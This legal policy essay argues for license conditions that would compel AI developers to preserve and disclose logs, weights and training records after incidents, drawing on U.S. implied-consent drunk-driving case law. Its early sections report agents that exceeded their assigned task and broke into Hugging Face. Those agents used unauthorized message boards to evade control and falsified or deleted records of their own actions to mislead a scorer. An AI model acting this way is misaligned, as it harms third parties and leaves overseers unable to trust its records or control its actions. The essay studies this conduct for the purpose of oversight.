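Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that it arguably did not apply. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the law could apply only through its clause on deception. They doubted that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the agents might just have used every available means to finish the task. They thought it would be hardest to show that the episode had materially increased catastrophic risk.

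The METR findings, published a month later, strengthen the case for deception. Agents researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions because they believed the scorer would read them. METR estimates that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contain falsified entries. But a careful lawyer could still advise against filing, because every successful falsification METR found was a small experiment and OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. The risk element also looks easier to meet than it did in July, because the agents both evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, two kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, though the harm did not reach the scale the definition requires.

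The case that a report was mandatory was probably stronger in Europe. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to the unreleased research model. The duty to report might have depended on the other 5 percent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released publicly midway through the incident.

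### Where to set the trigger, and who decides

Under a narrow trigger, companies report disasters the government would have read about anyway. A narrow trigger can also be circular. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require a company to establish deception or increased risk before it reports, because the report is supposed to produce that information. In this case, the best evidence of deception came from about 1,300 transcripts that outsiders could read only because OpenAI invited them to.

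A broad trigger has different drawbacks, which grow with how much the company must hand over. Models often try to cheat on tests. If every attempt were grounds for demanding a model's weights, developers would face constant demands. They would also have a reason to monitor their agents less, because they would then find fewer incidents.

Arnold and Llerena suggest wide categories for light reporting duties and narrow ones for heavier disclosures. Under a license condition designed this way, an event such as a model's escape from its test environment would trigger only a notice and an order to preserve evidence. Unauthorized entry into someone else's computer system would require disclosure of the logs. Disclosure of the weights would require a more serious event, or a finding that the logs had failed to explain what happened. Unauthorized entry is a good middle trigger because the victim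 can confirm it and nobody has to decide what the agent intended. This trigger would have covered the Hugging Face incident and would cover the one at the hosting company in the hypothetical.

OpenAI's record shows that a law relying on the developer to recognize an incident can fail badly, even without bad faith. The company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the agents' shared software server. OpenAI took that server offline, fixed the flaw it had found, and resumed testing on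 July 7. In its report, OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders had not grasped the significance of the message board.

It is hard to say when a company in that position discovered anything. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from discovery. Under Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it runs from when the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief". The Illinois wording is better, but it still leaves room for argument over whether an on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. A license condition could settle that by stating that it does.

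Both states also accept reports from the public, but their agencies only have to review those from developers. Hugging Face could have reported the attack on July 16, but it could not have named the developer. Neither state gives its agency an express power to declare that an incident has occurred. Without that power, the proposal would fail, because a developer that alone decides whether the duty applies could avoid disclosure without ever refusing a demand, by concluding that nothing serious happened. The regulator would need its own power to invoke the condition under a stated standard, such as reasonable belief, and the developer would need a quick way to contest that decision.

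### What logs can answer

Investigators want to know what happened, whether it would happen again, and why the model was inclined to do it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data and design; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, meaning observable failures in how an agent reads its inputs, makes decisions or acts. They match each cause to the evidence that could test it. Records of a model's reasoning and actions are relevant to all three kinds of cause, while documentation of how the developer built the system is relevant only to system factors.

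Logs are the best evidence of the order of events. From the transcripts and a copy of the message board, METR could identify the agent that started the board, follow the search for Hugging Face passwords and access tokens from one agent to another, and date the main steps to within hours. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. These showed agents joining the attack while recognizing that it was outside their assigned task, which a list of commands alone would not have shown.

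Even this unusually rich record was incomplete. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts stopped early, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. They also couldn't read everything, so they searched the transcripts with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they concede they cannot rule out that it misled them. A regulator with the same files would have the same problem, and would need its own analysts and a model it had better reason to trust.

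A model's chain of thought is imperfect evidence of why it acted. Ezell and colleagues point out that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Logs of one event also don't show how the model would behave in another.

### What weights can answer, and when a rerun fails

With the weights, investigators can rerun the exact version and change one condition at a time. For example, they can remove the message board or make the task solvable, and see whether the break-in attempts stop. They can also compare the weights with an earlier version to look for a backdoor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that such internal techniques can indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

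METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and that seems hard to determine without running the model.

A rerun can easily fail to reproduce an incident because models choose their outputs partly at random, and the same input can lead to different actions. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main message board. A few reruns would probably miss that behavior, so investigators would need enough of them to estimate how often it occurs.

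The attack depended even more on its surroundings: many agents running at once, a shared server with unknown flaws, and an outside website with weaknesses of its own. To repeat the event, investigators would have to recreate all of these, including the server, which OpenAI has since removed from its test environment. Small changes can also hide the behavior. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the baseline when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding product.

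A developer could truthfully report that it had rerun the model and found nothing, but that result would be weak evidence about the incident. A rerun that doesn't reproduce the behavior counts in the developer's favor only if it used the original prompts, settings, tools and number of agents, and was repeated enough times. The license condition therefore has to cover those details as well as the weights. A rerun that does reproduce the behavior shows that the model can act this way in those conditions, but the cause of the incident may have been different.

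### What training records can answer

A model's weights don't show how training produced them. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that models produced during one of the training runs behind the research model. The rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply as training went on. OpenAI believes the habit spread from exercises that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool. In rare cases, agents improvised other channels, and training reinforced that too.

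The explanation of how the behavior arose in training is the most useful finding for preventing a repeat, and no outsider has checked it. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, and OpenAI redacted some of what METR wrote about the model's training. Under the proposed license condition, investigators could examine the training run themselves.

Investigators might not find a definite cause even with complete records. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had every record but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Ezell and colleagues use the case to show how little anyone knows about the effects of training choices.

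Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the three kinds of evidence with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer has "white-box" access to the model's weights and training data, and traces the behavior to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has "grey-box" access to logs and prompts, and can partly explain the behavior with medium confidence. The regulator starts with "black-box" access to only inputs and outputs, and can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why. By the time the regulator asks, the developer has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested this framework on real investigations, but current American reporting laws leave regulators in the same position. The license condition would give the regulator white-box access after an incident.

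### Keeping the evidence

Access is useless if the evidence is gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chip's working memory are lost first, often within a single request. Next is the full text the model was processing when it acted, unless someone logged it. Logs last as long as the company's retention policy allows. The databases an agent consults survive but keep changing. Weights and training data last longest, but they are the hardest for outsiders to access.

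The most fragile evidence survives only if the developer decided before the incident to record it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete inputs and outputs for each component, with timestamps, version identifiers, and notes on what changed between versions. They reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Under a 30-day rule, if an agent began misbehaving two months before anyone noticed, there would be no record of how the misbehavior started. Longer retention reduces users' privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest it mainly for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

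Emergency repairs can also destroy evidence. According to METR, OpenAI's replacement of the compromised server on July 6 erased every message on the earlier board, and METR saw no board activity from the ten days before. According to OpenAI's report, the company preserved the old server's storage. Both accounts may be true, but no outsider has examined that storage. On July 20, OpenAI shut down programs that the agents had created, wiped machines and began rebuilding whole systems. It had good reason to hurry because the agents had administrator access. A preservation rule should let a company contain an attack first, but require it to copy data before wiping it whenever it safely can.

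American AI laws contain almost no rules on preserving evidence from serious incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes the state statutes for requiring reports without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. California and Illinois require developers to keep the unredacted originals of published documents for five years, but that rule covers only paperwork. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found none that fully specifies what must be preserved when someone stops a system. The EU AI Act comes closest because it requires automatic event logs, but that duty applies to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Ordinary litigation rules require a company to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but by then it may have already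 deleted the relevant logs on schedule.

Investigators need to know that the model they receive is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped link between a model's behavior and the exact version that produced it. A developer could easily compute a hash of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the regulator before using the model. The hash reveals nothing about the weights. After an incident, the regulator could detect a substitution by comparing hashes.

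### Access and the risk of theft

A developer can let investigators use a model in three main ways: by letting them query it over the internet, by letting them use it on the developer's premises, or by giving them a copy.

Query access requires the fewest resources and leaves the weights with the developer. But the developer controls the system being queried, including its version, instructions and filters, and the Codex result shows how much those can change. Query access also gives no view of the model's internals unless the developer builds a special interface.

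METR inspected on site, and the process went better than skeptics might expect. METR took no payment, spoke with nine researchers, and received more data each time it pointed out a gap. The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, grew to about 1,300. But the three investigators had only six days in total. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to seven questions, and could redact anything that wasn't public. The scope left out the earlier episodes in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. METR also acknowledged that its judgment calls about drafting and redactions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to be there would not have to weigh that risk.

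If the government held a copy of a model's weights, investigators would not have to depend on the developer's schedule or machines. But the copy could be stolen. A thief with the weights of a frontier model could run it without safeguards, and nobody could recall the stolen copy. The danger is greatest for the models that an incident would bring to a regulator, such as one that has just broken into another company. Government systems are not reliably secure. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

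Each copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so the flaws in the developer's own security, which the events of July exposed, do not justify making a second copy for the regulator. The regulator would also need enough computing power to run the model. In most investigations, a copy would add little to on-site work, provided that the developer has to preserve the weights, the hash on file proves that they are genuine, and investigators can run their own tests on the developer's hardware. Illinois similarly lets developers confine private auditors to the developers' premises and forbid them to copy anything.

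The objection therefore rules out a routine right to copies, but developers should still have to give investigators access. A copy would make sense only when on-site work fails, for instance because the developer is going out of business or investigators catch it tampering with evidence. The copy should then go to a facility that already guards comparable secrets. The Department of Energy, which would run the testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, has long protected nuclear weapons designs.

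## Implied consent in drunk-driving law

How much the AI proposal can borrow from drunk-driving law depends on the effect a driver's implied consent has in court, which is weaker than the term suggests.

### How the statutes work

Wisconsin's statute is typical. The U.S. Supreme Court set out its steps in 2019 in *Mitchell v. Wisconsin*, a case about an unconscious driver:

1. A person drives on the state's roads. Under the statute, that alone counts as consent to a breath or blood test.
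2. An officer has reason to believe that the driver has committed an alcohol or drug offense.
3. The officer reads aloud a notice that explains the test, the driver's options and the consequences of each.
4. The officer asks the driver to take the test.
5. If the driver agrees and the result is over the limit, the state suspends the driver's license. If the driver refuses, nobody performs the test, but the state revokes the license and prosecutors can use the refusal in court.

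The second step varies by state. Thirty-one states require an arrest first, and the rest accept probable cause (solid factual grounds for suspicion) or an equivalent, according to a 2016 Justice Department filing by Verrilli, Caldwell and colleagues, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*.

Drivers can refuse testing because states let them. The Constitution allows police with a warrant to have blood drawn from a driver who objects, but most states restrict or forbid such tests, and some forbid them even with a warrant. These states want to avoid violent struggles between drunk people, officers and nurses. A breath test also requires a long, deep breath, which police cannot force a driver to give.

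Verrilli and colleagues put the refusal rate at about a quarter of drivers arrested for drunk driving between 1996 and 2001, and several states reported rates above 70 percent. When the first statutes passed, refusing the test meant losing a license, which was also the worst penalty courts normally imposed for drunk driving itself. Legislatures then made the penalties for drunk driving much harsher, and repeat offenders realized that they would be punished less for refusing than for a high reading. An AI developer could likewise decide that it would rather lose its license than disclose its logs.

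### From lawsuits to breath tests

The idea that driving can count as consent is older than the breath test. In the 1920s, a Massachusetts court could not summon a person who lived in another state, so a visiting driver could injure someone and avoid being sued there by going home. The legislature declared that any nonresident who used the state's roads had appointed a state official, the registrar, to receive lawsuits over accidents there. A Pennsylvania driver named Hess, sued by a man he had injured on a Massachusetts highway, argued that the law violated due process.

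The Supreme Court ruled against Hess in *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927). The justices reasoned that Massachusetts could have kept him off its roads until he signed a formal appointment, so it could treat his driving as if he had signed. They called cars "dangerous machines" and noted that the statute covered only suits over road accidents, required that the driver actually receive notice, and let the court give him time to prepare a defense. Hess lost the advantage of being sued at home, but the case did not involve a search.

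In 1953, New York made consent to a chemical test a condition of driving. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law for states, adopted the approach in 1962. All fifty states now have a version of this rule, and the federal government has similar rules for national parks and military bases.

### Three kinds of consent

The word "consent" covers three arrangements here. A person gives actual consent by freely agreeing to a search. A judge looks at all the circumstances to decide whether the agreement was voluntary, and the person can generally withdraw it. A statute attributes deemed consent to anyone who does a certain thing, and the person may not know about it. A condition on a benefit requires the holder to do something or lose the benefit, and it can apply even if nobody agreed to anything.

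Actual consent is a settled exception to the warrant requirement, but implied consent is not. A condition of driving that penalizes drivers for refusing a search gives officials no power to search them, and drivers can still refuse.

Implied consent statutes deem drivers to have consented to testing, but in most states they work as a condition on the license, since a driver who refuses the test is not tested and loses the license. The ideas of consent and condition conflicted in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), a Supreme Court case about criminal penalties for refusal. According to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Implied Consent* (2016), Justice Samuel Alito asked at oral argument why the statute was not simply an agreement to exchange a license for a test. *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, by Birchfield's lawyers Herbel, Fidell and colleagues, had argued that nothing suggested Birchfield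 had consented to the condition, or even known about it, when he started driving. The brief accepted that a state can sometimes withdraw a benefit from someone who breaks its terms, but objected to going further and punishing him for breaking a promise he never made.

The objection that drivers may not know they have consented has much less force against an AI developer, which would apply for its license with legal advice. Its signature would be better evidence of agreement than anything a driver does. But the developer would be agreeing years before the incident to a search whose scope nobody could yet describe, and the government would control whether it could do business. If the developer withdrew its consent after the incident, the government would face the same question as when a driver refuses, which is whether the earlier promise still authorizes a search.

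### What courts have relied on instead

The Supreme Court has upheld blood tests several times on grounds other than implied consent. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), a man crashed his car into a tree after drinking, and a police officer arrested him in the hospital. He refused a blood test on his lawyer's advice, but a physician drew his blood anyway at the officer's direction. Five of the nine justices upheld the search because the officer had probable cause, the alcohol in the man's blood was disappearing, and the trip to the hospital and the inspection of the crash scene had left no time to get a warrant from a magistrate. Consent played no part in the ruling because he had refused. The majority limited the ruling to the facts of the case.

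Missouri later tried to turn that ruling into a general rule. An officer stopped Tyler McNeely's truck at about 2:08 a.m. and read him the standard implied consent form at a hospital. McNeely refused the test, but the officer ordered a blood draw anyway and had the sample by 2:35. Missouri argued that the natural loss of alcohol from the blood always creates an emergency. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Court disagreed, holding that police must get a warrant when they can reasonably do so without seriously weakening the test. Four justices added that states had other ways to obtain the evidence, including implied consent laws that impose "significant consequences" on drivers who withdraw consent. They were describing a way to persuade drivers to cooperate, not a power to take blood from those who refuse.

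In *Mitchell*, the Supreme Court had its best opportunity to endorse deemed consent. Police in Wisconsin arrested Gerald Mitchell, who could barely stand, and he passed out on the way to a hospital. The officer read him the notice, got no answer and had his blood drawn. Under the state's statute, an unconscious driver is presumed not to have withdrawn consent. Wisconsin conceded that there had been no emergency and relied only on the statute to defend the search. The Court took the case to decide whether such a statute creates an exception to the warrant requirement.

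In *Mitchell v. Wisconsin* (2019), the Supreme Court did not decide whether implied-consent laws create actual consent to a blood test, and no justice adopted Wisconsin's theory that they do. Four justices held instead that an unconscious driver almost always creates an emergency. The state had given up that argument, so their use of it suggests some reluctance to rely on implied consent. They also wrote that the Court's decisions "have not rested on the idea" that these laws create actual consent to every search they authorize. Justice Clarence Thomas supplied the fifth vote, also on emergency grounds. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for three dissenters, would have held that no statute can create the consent the Fourth Amendment requires. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately, and Idaho's highest court later quoted his complaint in *State v. Pool* (2020): "We took this case to decide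 whether Wisconsin drivers impliedly consent".

State courts have been blunter. Nevada's supreme court struck down a provision that made a driver's consent irrevocable, according to a National District Attorneys Association newsletter. A Texas appeals court refused to treat implied consent as an automatic exception to the warrant requirement. In 2014 the Idaho Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that anyone on the road had already agreed for good, and held that the statute did not justify a warrantless blood draw from a driver who refuses or objects, Courthouse News reported. A North Carolina court counted the statute and the decision to drive as factors in deciding whether a driver had consented, but held that the statute alone was not enough, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*.

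A driver's spoken agreement may not establish valid consent either. Courts in Arizona and Minnesota both ask whether the driver agreed voluntarily, apart from any consent implied by statute, and in 2013 they reached opposite results on different facts, according to the UNC School of Government's *Re-examining Implied Consent After McNeely, Part II* (2013). Denning's *Breath Tests Incident to Arrest are Reasonable* describes a 2015 Georgia case in which a driver agreed to a blood draw after hearing that he would lose his license for a year if he refused. The Georgia Supreme Court held that his agreement did not by itself prove voluntary consent. A developer that hands over its weights because the regulator has threatened its license could likewise argue that it did not consent voluntarily.

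Some judges have accepted that statutory consent can be enough for a blood draw, but their position has weakened. When Wisconsin's highest court upheld the blood draw in Mitchell's case in 2018, only three of the seven justices supported the consent theory, and two others who voted to uphold the draw rejected it, Law360 reported. In 2017, Colorado's supreme court accepted that statutory consent can be enough in a case about an unconscious driver. In 2024 it held that a suspect who objects can revoke that consent, and that police then need a warrant, according to The Gazette.

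This makes the AI proposal's third premise (that a developer which accepted the condition must disclose without a warrant) hard to defend on implied consent alone. To get the files after a refusal, a regulator would need a warrant, a subpoena or the rule for closely regulated industries. The drunk-driving cases best support revoking the license of a developer that refuses. The justices in *Mitchell* repeated an earlier description of automatic license revocation as "unquestionably legitimate".

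### Drivers and developers compared

The analogy has to hold in more than one respect, and it is much better in some than in others.

Drivers use roads that the state builds and polices, while a developer releases a model from its own computers. *Hess* treated driving as consent because the state had the power to keep a driver off the road, and the justices noted that a state had no such power to stop an individual from another state from doing business. This makes the AI case weaker, because the government must first establish its right to require a license at all. The best reply is that governments license pharmacies and nuclear plants on private land because of the danger to other people. The evidence is also closely connected to the incident, just as an alcohol test measures what makes the driving dangerous. In the hypothetical break-in at the hosting company, the logs bear directly on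 whether the developer can safely run agents. The connection is weaker when the condition covers models in testing.

The analogy is also weak on suspicion. An officer must have grounds to think that a particular driver committed a crime before any test, whereas a serious incident shows that something went wrong, and the developer may have broken no law. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld mandatory drug and alcohol tests for railroad crews after certain accidents, without requiring suspicion of any particular employee. An incident can also be easier to verify than an officer's impression of slurred speech, especially if the trigger is unauthorized entry into a computer system. This part of the analogy would not apply to a demand with no trigger, like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

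*Schmerber* and *Mitchell* rested mainly on time pressure, and that reasoning mostly counts against the AI proposal. Alcohol leaves the blood at 0.01 to 0.025 percentage points an hour, so a driver at 0.10 percent can fall below the 0.08 limit in one to two hours. Most of the evidence in an AI case lasts far longer. Supporters can answer that a company can delete files on purpose, while a driver cannot make alcohol leave his blood faster, and that OpenAI's emergency repairs in July erased messages investigators wanted. Those risks justify an immediate order to preserve evidence. Once the files are safe, a judge has time to review the demand, so the emergency cases give a regulator little reason to skip that review.

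Requiring AI developers to disclose logs is easier to defend than requiring drivers to give blood because it involves no physical intrusion. A blood draw pierces the skin, and the majority in *Schmerber* allowed only "minor intrusions" under strict limits. Opponents can point out that the Fourth Amendment protects "papers" by name alongside "persons", and that the *Schmerber* majority treated a suspect's own papers as better protected against self-incrimination than his blood. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, called it a "strange hierarchy of values" to allow the taking of blood but forbid the compelled production of "lifeless papers". Because of the collective entity rule, however, the stronger protection of papers against self-incrimination does little to help a developer.

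The biggest problem for the analogy is the amount of information taken. In *Birchfield*, the justices allowed breath tests without a warrant after a drunk-driving arrest, but not blood tests. Denning explains that this was partly because a breath test reveals "only one bit of information", the amount of alcohol in the breath. Police can keep a blood sample and learn other things from it, such as whether a person is pregnant or taking medication. Model weights raise the same problem to a much greater degree, because whoever holds them can study every ability the model has, including those unrelated to the incident.

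The demand for disclosure would be more like a breath test if it started with the logs of the agents involved for the days in question and if the law banned any use of the results outside the investigation. It would still be broader, because a log of what an agent read and wrote contains much more information than the single number from a breath test.

The last difference, between a person and a company, favors the proposal. Drivers face the demand when they are often drunk and it is late at night, after hearing a notice they may not understand. A frontier developer has lawyers, knows the statute and can negotiate over the rules before they take effect. Courts also treated business activity as consent long before they treated driving that way. *Hess* relied in part on cases about out-of-state companies, the oldest from the 1850s, and in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023) the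 Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which a company that registers to do business there consents to suits in its courts. But these cases, like *Hess*, concern where a defendant can be sued, and they do not establish that registering gives officials access to a company's files. A developer could also argue that it has less choice than a driver, who can take the bus, because a company that exists to build frontier models has no other business to turn to.

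### Whether a developer should be able to refuse

A legislature that copied the drunk-driving statutes would also have to decide whether to let AI companies refuse, as drivers can. States gave drivers that option largely to avoid physical struggles with officers and nurses, and collecting a company's records doesn't carry that risk. An AI statute could therefore let the regulator go to court for the records after a refusal and still penalize the refusal.

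Without a court route, a refusal can end the inquiry. In Minnesota, once a driver refuses, "a test must not be given". Under a similar rule, a developer could keep a damaging log secret permanently by giving up its license, and a company already planning to withdraw the model might prefer to do that.

The penalty would still be necessary because some of the evidence, like a breath sample, requires cooperation to obtain. OpenAI encrypted the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Officials could seize the disks with a warrant, but to run the model as it ran on the day of the incident, they would also need the company's keys, its software and probably some of its engineers. Driver's license revocation was designed to induce this kind of cooperation.

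## Penalties for refusal that courts have accepted

A driver who refuses an alcohol test can lose his license, have a prosecutor tell the jury about the refusal, pay a fine or go to jail. Courts have accepted the milder penalties readily and the harsher ones only in part. A company cannot go to jail, and a frontier AI developer could pay many fines without much trouble, but a suspended license would stop its sales. Courts approve license suspension most easily for drivers, but a developer has the most reason to fear it, so a judge might want more procedure before a regulator used it.

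### Suspending a license before a hearing

Georgia used to suspend the license of an uninsured driver after an accident unless he posted security for the damages claimed. One uninsured driver, a clergyman named Bell, drove to three rural communities for his ministry. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. The state gave him a hearing but refused to consider whether he was at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for him. The justices reasoned that Georgia could have required every driver to carry insurance from the start, but that a person who already holds a license may need it to earn a living. Except in an emergency, the state had to consider whether Bell was likely to be liable before it took his license.

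Drivers who refuse breath tests get less protection. Police in Acton, Massachusetts, arrested Donald Montrym for drunk driving after a collision in May 1976. He refused a breath test at 8:45 p.m. and changed his mind about 20 minutes later, after talking to a lawyer, but the police would no longer test him. A state court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, apparently for that reason. The registrar still suspended his license for 90 days, as the statute required, without first holding a hearing.

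In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a Massachusetts statute that suspended the license of a driver who refused a breath test, without a hearing first. The majority weighed what the driver stood to lose, how likely the procedure was to produce a mistake, and what the state would lose by adding a hearing. The suspension could last no more than 90 days, and a driver could go to a registrar's office and ask for a hearing the same day. The majority thought mistakes were unlikely because the arresting officer saw the refusal, swore to it and needed another witness to sign the report. It also reasoned that a prior hearing would encourage drivers to refuse the test and use the hearing to delay suspension. The dissenters replied that the state was punishing a failure to cooperate rather than responding to an emergency, and that Montrym disputed whether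 the police had warned him about the suspension.

An AI developer could distinguish its case from Montrym's on most of these points. It would lose far more in 90 days than he did, and it probably could not recover the lost sales from the government if the suspension turned out to be wrong. Mistakes are also more likely, because it is easy to establish whether a driver took a breath test, while a developer that delivered most of its logs and objected to the rest may sincerely believe that it complied. The majority's worry about delay still applies, since AI companies can afford very good lawyers who could prolong the proceedings, but its worry about a flood of hearings does not, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

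The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a professional license on the same day in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The justices allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing but ruled in his favor because the state did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. In *Illinois v. Batchelder* (1983), the Court held that a driver who gets a hearing before losing his license for refusing a breath test has received all the process the Constitution requires.

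A legislature that wanted to be safe would offer the developer a quick hearing before any suspension. If it allowed immediate suspension, it should keep the suspension short and guarantee a hearing within days. Permanent revocation without a prior hearing would probably fail under *Bell*.

A federal license would also come under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency procedure. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the act usually requires it to give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, except in cases of willful violations or threats to public health or safety. A flat refusal to produce any logs would be willful, but a good-faith dispute over a few files might not be.

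### Using the refusal as evidence

In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could let prosecutors tell a jury that a driver had refused a blood test. Police had stopped Neville for failing to halt at a stop sign. He staggered out of the car and refused the test, saying, "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." The Court found no violation of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids only compelled testimony. The state could have forced Neville to take the test, so it did not compel his refusal by letting him choose between the test and the consequences of refusing. The majority called his right to refuse "a matter of grace" from the legislature. The Court also held that the officers did not have to warn him that prosecutors could use the refusal at trial.

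Some state courts have reached a different result under their own constitutions. In *Elliott v. The State* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that prosecutors could not use Andrea Elliott's refusal of a breath test against her. The court had held in 2017 that Georgia's privilege, unlike the federal one, includes a right to refuse to perform an act. A guide for the state's judges, the Municipal Judges Bulletin's *In Out Admissibility of Breath Tests Blood Tests and Refusals* (2020), predicted that Georgia courts would probably exclude refusals of blood tests too, because the state requires actual consent for those tests. A Georgia trial judge excluded one such refusal in *State v. Dias*, and the prosecution appealed.

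Wisconsin lets prosecutors use a driver's refusal as evidence that he knew he was guilty, according to the law review article *Don't Hold Your Breath*. Pennsylvania's supreme court also allowed evidence of a refused blood test in *Commonwealth v. Bell* (2019).

Georgia's approach would do little for an AI company, which has no federal privilege against self-incrimination under the collective entity rule. The Supreme Court accepted a harsher evidentiary penalty against a corporation long before *Neville*. When the Hammond Packing Company refused to produce documents and witnesses in an Arkansas antitrust case, the state court threw out its defense and entered judgment against it. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909), reasoning that a court may presume that a party withholding evidence has no good defense.

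The presumption is weaker for a developer that refuses to surrender model weights. A driver has few innocent reasons to refuse a breath test, but a developer may fear that a government copy will leak. Even in *Neville*, the majority considered a refusal much weaker evidence than a failed test. Refusing to produce two days of one agent's logs would be more damning than refusing to surrender weights, especially if the regulator had agreed to remove customers' data. If the developer in the hypothetical break-in withheld its logs, a statute could let the regulator presume at the license hearing that the company had failed to contain its agent. The company could rebut the presumption by producing the logs.

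### Civil fines

In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld daily fines on a company for withholding information from a regulator. The FTC had ordered St. Regis to file reports during an antitrust investigation, and the company held some of the information back. The statute set a penalty of $100 for each day of default. St. Regis complained that it had no safe way to test the orders while the fines accumulated, but it had not asked a court to protect it in the meantime. The bills in Congress would set daily fines as much as ten thousand times higher, and a company facing those fines would have a better argument that it cannot afford to wait for a ruling.

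The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the leading case also involved a failure to give the government information. Customs inspectors caught Hosep Bajakajian leaving the country with $357,144 that he had not reported. He had obtained the money lawfully, and the government tried to keep all of it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), five justices held that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to the offense, because the only harm was that the government would not have known the money was leaving.

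A developer that refused to disclose would make the same argument. The regulator's best reply is that the missing information concerns a danger to other people, which was not true of Bajakajian's cash. That reply is strong after a serious incident but weak for a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's, which would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for withholding a model's weights even if the model had never hurt anyone. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects corporations.

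### Criminal punishment and *Birchfield*

According to Verrilli and colleagues, by 2016 twelve states had made it a crime to refuse an alcohol test, at least in aggravated cases, and federal rules did the same for national parks. The Supreme Court considered these laws in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), which combined the cases of three drivers.

Danny Birchfield drove into a ditch in North Dakota, and a roadside breath test put his alcohol level at more than three times the legal limit. After his arrest he refused a blood test. He pleaded guilty to the crime of refusing but reserved the right to challenge the law, and his sentence included 30 days in jail, most of it suspended.

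William Bernard faced at least three years in prison in Minnesota for refusing a breath test at a police station, because he had four earlier convictions for impaired driving. Police had identified him from witnesses' descriptions as the driver of a truck stuck in a river at a boat launch. He was holding the keys but denied having driven it.

Steve Beylund nearly drove into a stop sign in North Dakota. He agreed to a blood test after an officer told him that refusing was a crime. The result was more than three times the legal alcohol limit, and the state suspended his license for two years.

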